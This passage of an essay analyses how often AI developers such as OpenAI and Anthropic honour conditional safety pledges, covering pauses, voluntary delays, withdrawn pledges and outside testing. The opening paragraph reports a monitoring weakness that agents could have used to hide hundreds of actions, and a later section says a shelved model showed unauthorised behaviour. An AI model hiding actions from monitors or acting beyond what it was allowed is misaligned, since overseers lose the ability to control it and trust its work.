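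Part of OpenAI's account has outside support. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026), the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers then published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. It is harder to confirm how good the safeguards are. On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

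OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Until then, the public had no way to know that the promise had been tested, and the delay was twice as long as the pause itself. It would have been much easier to score a promise to announce the restart in advance and let an outside reviewer examine the new safeguards first.

### Restraint that nobody promised

During the September pause OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR. It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

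Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like voluntary restraint, since Jain did not mention a duty under the framework. This is a little uncertain, because the framework forbids releasing a High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards. If the model was at one of those levels and "the bar" was the framework's, OpenAI kept a promise; otherwise, the case belongs in a separate list.

Anthropic's recent delay is a clearer case. Amodei (2026) called for slower and more careful development of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his argument in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* that six weeks is substantial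 when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Nine months after it gave up its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed a model even though no pledge required it to. This is good evidence that the company will accept some commercial cost for safety, and it should raise our estimate of how well Anthropic would behave near a dangerous threshold. But the delay lasted only six weeks, whereas the old pledge could have required a pause for as long as the safeguards were missing.

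Voluntary delays should not count towards the honouring rate. If a company has kept three promises and broken one, adding two voluntary delays as successes would raise its rate from 75% to 83%. Nobody records the occasions when the company could have delayed a model and chose not to, so including voluntary delays can only raise the rate. After the summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked in Fortune (2026) for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions. A company that delays models at its own discretion may be quite cautious, but its competitors and the public cannot plan around those delays.

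A developer that voluntarily delays training can make new promises when it does so. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will delay training further if, in January, it judges its safety and security improvements insufficient. Anthropic will also try out a rule against using a model that advances the frontier to improve the next generation during the first 14 days after the model's training ends. The waiting period is exact enough to score whether Anthropic kept to it, but only Anthropic can see when training ended and what its staff did with the model.

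Amodei's essay also contains a much vaguer promise. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The trigger is a change in the company's beliefs, and no outsider could show that it had occurred unless Anthropic admitted it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI made a promise of this kind in the Seoul commitments. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks tolerable.

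KTVU lists security incidents in 2026 that involved models from Google and Meta. An incident is a good reason to ask whether a model had crossed a threshold, but it triggers a promise only if the company's policy makes it a trigger. To score a promise, an observer would need the threshold in force on the day of the incident, the company's evaluation of that model and the date of the company's decision. The same applies to xAI. Without these details, the observer should list all three companies as unknown, and their absence from a table of tests is not evidence that they kept or broke their promises.

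The available cases probably come from the more open companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also had the two highest scores for documenting their White House commitments. If more open companies tend to be more reliable, these cases will make the industry look more reliable than it is.

### Judges outside the company

Both companies made proposals in late November that would change, to different degrees, who controls the test. Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments when companies start training a new frontier model or using one internally, with testing by the government or licensed third parties. Authorities could block training or deployment if safety had not kept pace with capability. He also proposes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successor, compared with the 14 days his company is trying.

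With an outside tester, a company could no longer decide alone that a trigger had not occurred. The tester could still make mistakes and would depend on the company for access, but it would gain less from missing a trigger. If officials would take the blame for a missed danger, the tester might even err toward false alarms, and the record would then include more of them.

OpenAI proposes shared limits on capability and wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards when a model is about to exceed one. Shared limits would help with the problem of companies writing their own thresholds, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves enforcement open. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,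 concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the limit. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so third parties can't verify them.

### Scoring withdrawal before the test

Anthropic's pause pledge was never declared to have been triggered, so it is not obvious how to count it. Suppose companies have made ten conditional pledges. They kept three, broke one, and withdrew two before the trigger occurred. The other four remain untested.

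| Treatment of the two withdrawn pledges | Calculation | Honouring rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3 / 4 | 75% |
| Count them as failures | 3 / 6 | 50% |
| Assume the companies would have kept them | 5 / 6 | 83% |

If we leave out the withdrawn pledges and use 75% as the estimate for all six, we assume that the companies would have kept the withdrawn pledges at the same rate as the others. Without that assumption, the share of the six that companies kept or would have kept could be anywhere from 50% to 83%. Including the four untested pledges widens the range to between 30% and 90% for all ten.

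The assumption would be reasonable if companies withdrew pledges for reasons unrelated to whether they would keep them, such as a merger or a general reorganisation of their policies. It fails if the companies that withdraw are the ones that expect to break their pledges, and they have more reason to withdraw as the trigger approaches. While the trigger is distant, a pledge requires little of a company and brings good publicity. Once a model is nearly at the threshold, the company can see what keeping the pledge would involve, and withdrawing may look better than breaking it.

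Suppose 100 companies have firm pledges that they would keep 90% of the time, and another 100 have soft pledges that they would keep 30% of the time. As the triggering events approach, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second withdraw their pledges.

| | Pledges | Withdrawn | Tested | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 100 | 10 | 90 | 81 |
| Soft | 100 | 80 | 20 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 90 | 110 | 87 |

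The observed honouring rate is 87 out of 110, or 79%. If nobody had been able to withdraw, it would have been 60%, the true average reliability. The error comes from which pledges drop out rather than how many, as it does with alliances that war rarely tests.

Counting every withdrawal as a failure gives 87 out of 200, or about 44%. This underestimates underlying reliability, because some of the companies that withdrew would have kept their word. But because a withdrawn pledge gives no protection, 44% is the right figure for how often a pledge leads to the promised restraint when the trigger arrives.

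Reporting the outcomes separately is better than choosing one rate. Of the six hypothetical pledges that are no longer pending, companies kept three (50%), broke one (17%) and withdrew two (33%). An analyst can then judge each withdrawal by its timing. If one company withdrew years before any model came close to the trigger, the analyst might give that pledge the usual 75% chance of being kept. If the other withdrew a few months before its trigger, 20% might be more realistic. The estimate for all six would then be (3 + 0.75 + 0.2) / 6, or about 66%.

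The same method can be applied to the real cases. Of the six promises by Anthropic and OpenAI, four were tested. The companies kept three on a lenient reading, and one is disputed. Leaving out Anthropic's withdrawn pledge, the honouring rate is 75% if the disputed promise counts as broken and 100% if it counts as kept. Counting the withdrawal as a failure lowers these rates to 60% and 80%. Four tests, two of them about the same model, are too few to use any of these figures as a forecast, and the scores also rely heavily on the companies' own accounts.

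### When revision is legitimate

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a safety promise. Anthropic wrote its first policy when its models were essentially chat interfaces, and could not have known exactly which tests would still be informative three years later. If every model passes a quick test of biological knowledge, a promise to pause whenever a model passes would stop development without evidence of danger. Keeping such a promise to protect a good record would be silly. Counting every revision as a failure would also discourage companies from correcting weak thresholds or making precise promises.

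A revision is easier to accept when the company explains it before a model comes close to the threshold and replaces the old duty with one at least as protective. It also helps if the old text still applies to models already in development, or if someone independent has to approve the change. A company can replace a bad test with a better one and still keep the substance of its promise, as long as it keeps the duty to act on the result.

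By these standards, the case for version 3.0 is mixed. Anthropic explained itself in unusual detail. Its argument about ambiguous tests is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker one to drop the pause, because the company had already shown with ASL-3 that it could act on uncertain results. The better argument for dropping the pause is that one company might have to stop indefinitely while less careful rivals carried on, which could leave the world no safer.

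But Anthropic knew about this problem before 2026. It writes that it recognised from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and that it hoped governments would help by the time it needed them. That help did not arrive. A pledge to pause only if governments also restrained other companies would have been honest about this dependence, though much less impressive. Since Anthropic made the pledge without that condition, and dropped it when its models had already approached some of the thresholds, an analyst should record a withdrawal close to the trigger and give the pledge a fairly low chance of having been kept.
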